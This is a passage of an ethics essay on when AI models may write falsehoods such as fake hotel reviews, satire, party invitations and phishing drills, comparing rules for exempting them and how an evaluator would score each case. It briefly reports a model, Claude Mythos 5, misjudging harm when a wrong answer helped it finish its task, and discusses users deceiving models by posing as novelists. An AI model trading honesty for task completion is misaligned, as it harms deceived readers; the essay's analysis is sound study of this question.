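The main argument for the all-audience rule is that the reader is the one deceived and never agreed to it. The hotel owner can treat the model's review as make-believe, but can't give up the traveller's interest in knowing whether a guest wrote it. Under the user rule, only the person who wants the falsehood has to recognise the frame. Bok observes that people who plan a lie easily convince themselves it is justified, but the people they lie to almost never agree.

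The user rule also lets users get a model's help with a lie by admitting to the model that it is one. The owner can't honestly write "We stayed three nights at the Vantry". If he tells a model that the sentence is untrue and asks for it anyway, the rule makes the model's part acceptable, even though the traveller reads the same false sentence.

Evans and colleagues point out that it is somewhat difficult to pay people to lie, because any of them might expose the scheme. A model removes this obstacle when it produces lies on a huge scale without involving another person. A model that refuses to produce them partly restores it.

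The damage extends beyond the traveller, for the reason Bok gives in her main argument against lying. A lie works only where most people tell the truth, so a liar benefits from honesty he doesn't practise. The owner's fake review persuades the traveller because thousands of guests have reviewed their stays honestly, and each fake she discovers gives her less reason to believe the honest ones.

Evans and colleagues also give the audience a role that the user rule leaves out. They would weight each interpretation of an ambiguous statement by how likely listeners are to adopt it, because a truthfulness standard is meant to keep listeners from being deceived. They would let an AI system say false things after announcing a story, but only for as long as its audience would expect the story to last, so a falsehood a week later isn't covered. Most of their discussion concerns people who hear from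 the AI directly, but they mention that a credulous person might repeat an AI's false statement, which could then reach Wikipedia and from there a book.

### The inattentive reader and the unknown reader

Under the all-audience rule, a satire can lose the exemption because one inattentive reader doesn't recognise it as satire. No writer can make a joke that everyone gets, and a label obvious enough to alert the last 2 percent of readers may spoil the joke for the rest.

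A defender of the rule can reply that it should apply to audiences as a whole rather than to every individual in them. Evans and colleagues propose a weighting for ambiguous statements that shows how this could work. Suppose 98 percent of readers take the 2.3 percent unemployment figure as a joke, which makes no claim about the economy, and 2 percent take it as fact. If the joke reading scores 1 for accuracy and the factual reading scores 0, the sentence scores 0.98. The posted review scores 0 because everyone takes it as fact.

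A test based on whether ordinary readers recognise the frame would protect satire, but it would also excuse some scams. Most people ignore a scam email, and the sender makes money only from the few who believe it. If everyone who didn't click in the Reuters study had recognised the emails as fakes, the test would have exempted those emails. The rule should therefore also require that a text's success not depend on people who miss the frame. This would exclude scams but still exempt satire, because a satirist gains nothing from readers who believe his figures.

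The other main objection is that a model can't verify claims about readers or foresee where a text will end up, so it can't know when a request arrives whether the rule will be met. To follow the rule, it would have to refuse every realistic review, including the novelist's and the teacher's.

The best reply is to judge the model by what it could have known. Evans and colleagues do this for factual claims, and would penalise a false statement only if it was negligent given the information the AI system had and what current AI can understand. They would compare the system with others in the same position rather than with its own abilities, so that companies have no incentive to release one that is slow to understand.

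The same standard can apply to claims about readers. A model would be at fault if comparable models would have noticed that the reader didn't share the frame. The model that believes someone convincingly posing as a novelist is then not at fault, but Claude Mythos 5 is, because newer models in similar exercises usually recognised that an attack would hurt an outsider. This reply replaces the all-audience rule with the foreseeable-audience rule, so the model doesn't protect the traveller if the owner lies to it well.

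### Lying, helping and refusing

People disagree about these cases partly because they don't separate the questions of whether the model lied, whether it helped someone else deceive, and whether it should have refused.

A model that drafts the review for the candid owner doesn't lie to him, for the same reason it doesn't lie to the satirist. If it posts the review itself, or answers the hotel's visitors as Nora, it states a falsehood to people who will believe it. Whether that is a lie depends on whether a model can intend to deceive. Evans and colleagues avoid this problem by defining an AI's lie as a false statement strongly selected for the speaker's benefit, with little or no effort to make it true. The posted review nearly fits, except that it benefits the hotel rather than the model. They would hold the owner responsible for falsehoods he instructed the model to produce, and the developer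 responsible for failures due mostly to building a system that doesn't reliably aim at the truth.

Helping is a matter of complicity, and criminal law is a partial guide to it. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a paper on crimes that people commit with AI agents, explains that under common law an accessory is generally liable only if the crime goes ahead. If a would-be bank robber gets help and then changes his mind, his helpers are not liable unless they encouraged him. A 2007 statute changed this in England, where assisting can now be an offence even if nobody commits the crime. By analogy, a model whose review stays in the owner's drafts folder has not helped to deceive anyone. But if the model added that the review would fill his rooms by Friday, it has encouraged him whether or not he posts it.

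The degree of complicity also depends on how much the help matters and what the helper knows. The candid owner has told the model his plan, so ignorance doesn't excuse its help. But the model contributes little to a single review, because he could write the eighty words himself in ten minutes. Rytr's heaviest users could not have typed tens of thousands of reviews themselves, so if those reviews went online, the software's contribution was very large.

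The model has to decide whether to refuse before anyone knows if the deception will happen, so it can't wait for the outcome, as the common law does. It has to weigh how likely the deception is, how bad it would be and what an honest user would lose. Whether it should refuse doesn't follow automatically from whether it lies or whether it helps somebody deceive. The model tells no lie in drafting the party invitation or the owner's review, and it helps somebody deceive in both cases. It has no good reason to refuse the invitation, which helps somebody deceive her brother, but it should refuse the review.

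Bok's *publicity test* explains the difference. Under this test, a lie is justified only if a reasonable public that knew about it would accept the reasons for it. That public includes travellers and rival hoteliers, who would not accept the fake hotel review. Most people with brothers would accept the lie about the surprise party. The drill probably passes if the staff know that drills happen. Satire passes even though the public knows that some readers will be fooled.

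Bok recommends asking other people, including those who see things differently, rather than relying on imagination alone. Fullinwider notes that someone about to lie can seldom do this, but a developer can, because it writes one rule for millions of conversations and has months to survey travellers, novelists and security managers. For individual requests, *Test to Determine Whether One Should Lie*, a version of Bok's procedure for counsellors, gives a workable order of questions. The counsellor first looks for a truthful alternative, then considers the moral arguments on each side, and then asks how the public would react.

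Philosophers disagree about whether morality has to be public in this way. Brad Hooker, in *Publicity in morality* (2010), defends the requirement that moral rules be suitable for everyone to know and teach, an idea that John Rawls traced back to Kant. He was replying to Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, who argue that an act can sometimes be right only if it stays secret. A developer can meet Hooker's requirement without spoiling a drill by publishing a rule that permits drills without announcing each one. The test's main weakness is the word "reasonable", because people who have thought carefully about ghostwritten op-eds still disagree about them, and the test doesn't settle whose view to follow.

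### How an evaluator would score the cases

In the table below, "yes" means the rule exempts the falsehood. In these scores, the assumed harm limit is $1,000, harm to people other than the reader counts, and advance notice counts as recognition. For the dubbed line, recognition requires viewers to know that the actress never said it.

| Case | User | All-audience | Foreseeable-audience | Harm | Split |
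|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review; owner says he will post it | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Review; owner pretends to be writing a novel | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, on what the model knew | Yes |
| Satire | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Novel | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Party invitation, drafted | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Party invitation, sent by an agent | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Phishing drill sent by an agent, no notice | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
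| The same drill, all staff notified | Yes | Yes, if nobody else sees it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Speech the minister believes | Nothing to exempt | Nothing to exempt | Nothing to exempt | Nothing to exempt | Nothing to exempt |
| Speech with a nurse she knows is invented | Yes | No | No | Probably | Unclear |
| Line to dub over an actress, who the model knows has not agreed | Yes | No | No | No | No |

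An evaluator who used the user rule would pass every model in these cases, so the scores would carry no information about people outside the conversation. The all-audience rule, by contrast, would fail a model both for helping with a novel and for helping with a fake review, so a developer that trained a model on its scores would get one that refused to help novelists.

The other three rules agree about the candid owner, the satire, the novel and the dubbed line, but differ over the party, the drill without notice and the nurse. The split rule matches common opinion on the drafted invitation, and it blocks the drill until the staff have notice. Its weak point is that it forbids an agent from sending the invitation itself, which hardly anyone objects to. A developer could add an exception for harmless falsehoods that the recipient will soon learn about, but an agent would then have to judge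 what is harmless, and Mythos 5 judged badly when a wrong answer helped it finish its task.

Only the user rule can be scored from the request and reply alone. For the others, the test case must also describe the eventual readers, what they have been told, and which of those facts were available to the model. The evaluator needs the last item to score the false novelist's case fairly. His review deceives the traveller, so the evaluator should record a harm, but the model shouldn't lose marks for it because the information it had didn't reveal the deception.

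The evaluator should also record separately whether the model lied, whether it helped someone deceive and whether it was right to comply. A single pass mark would treat the party invitation and the owner's review alike, because in both cases the model helped someone deceive without lying itself. Complying and refusing should not be the only options. The model could instead write "Keep Saturday evening free, I'm taking you to dinner" for the sister, which needs no exemption and still allows her party to go ahead.
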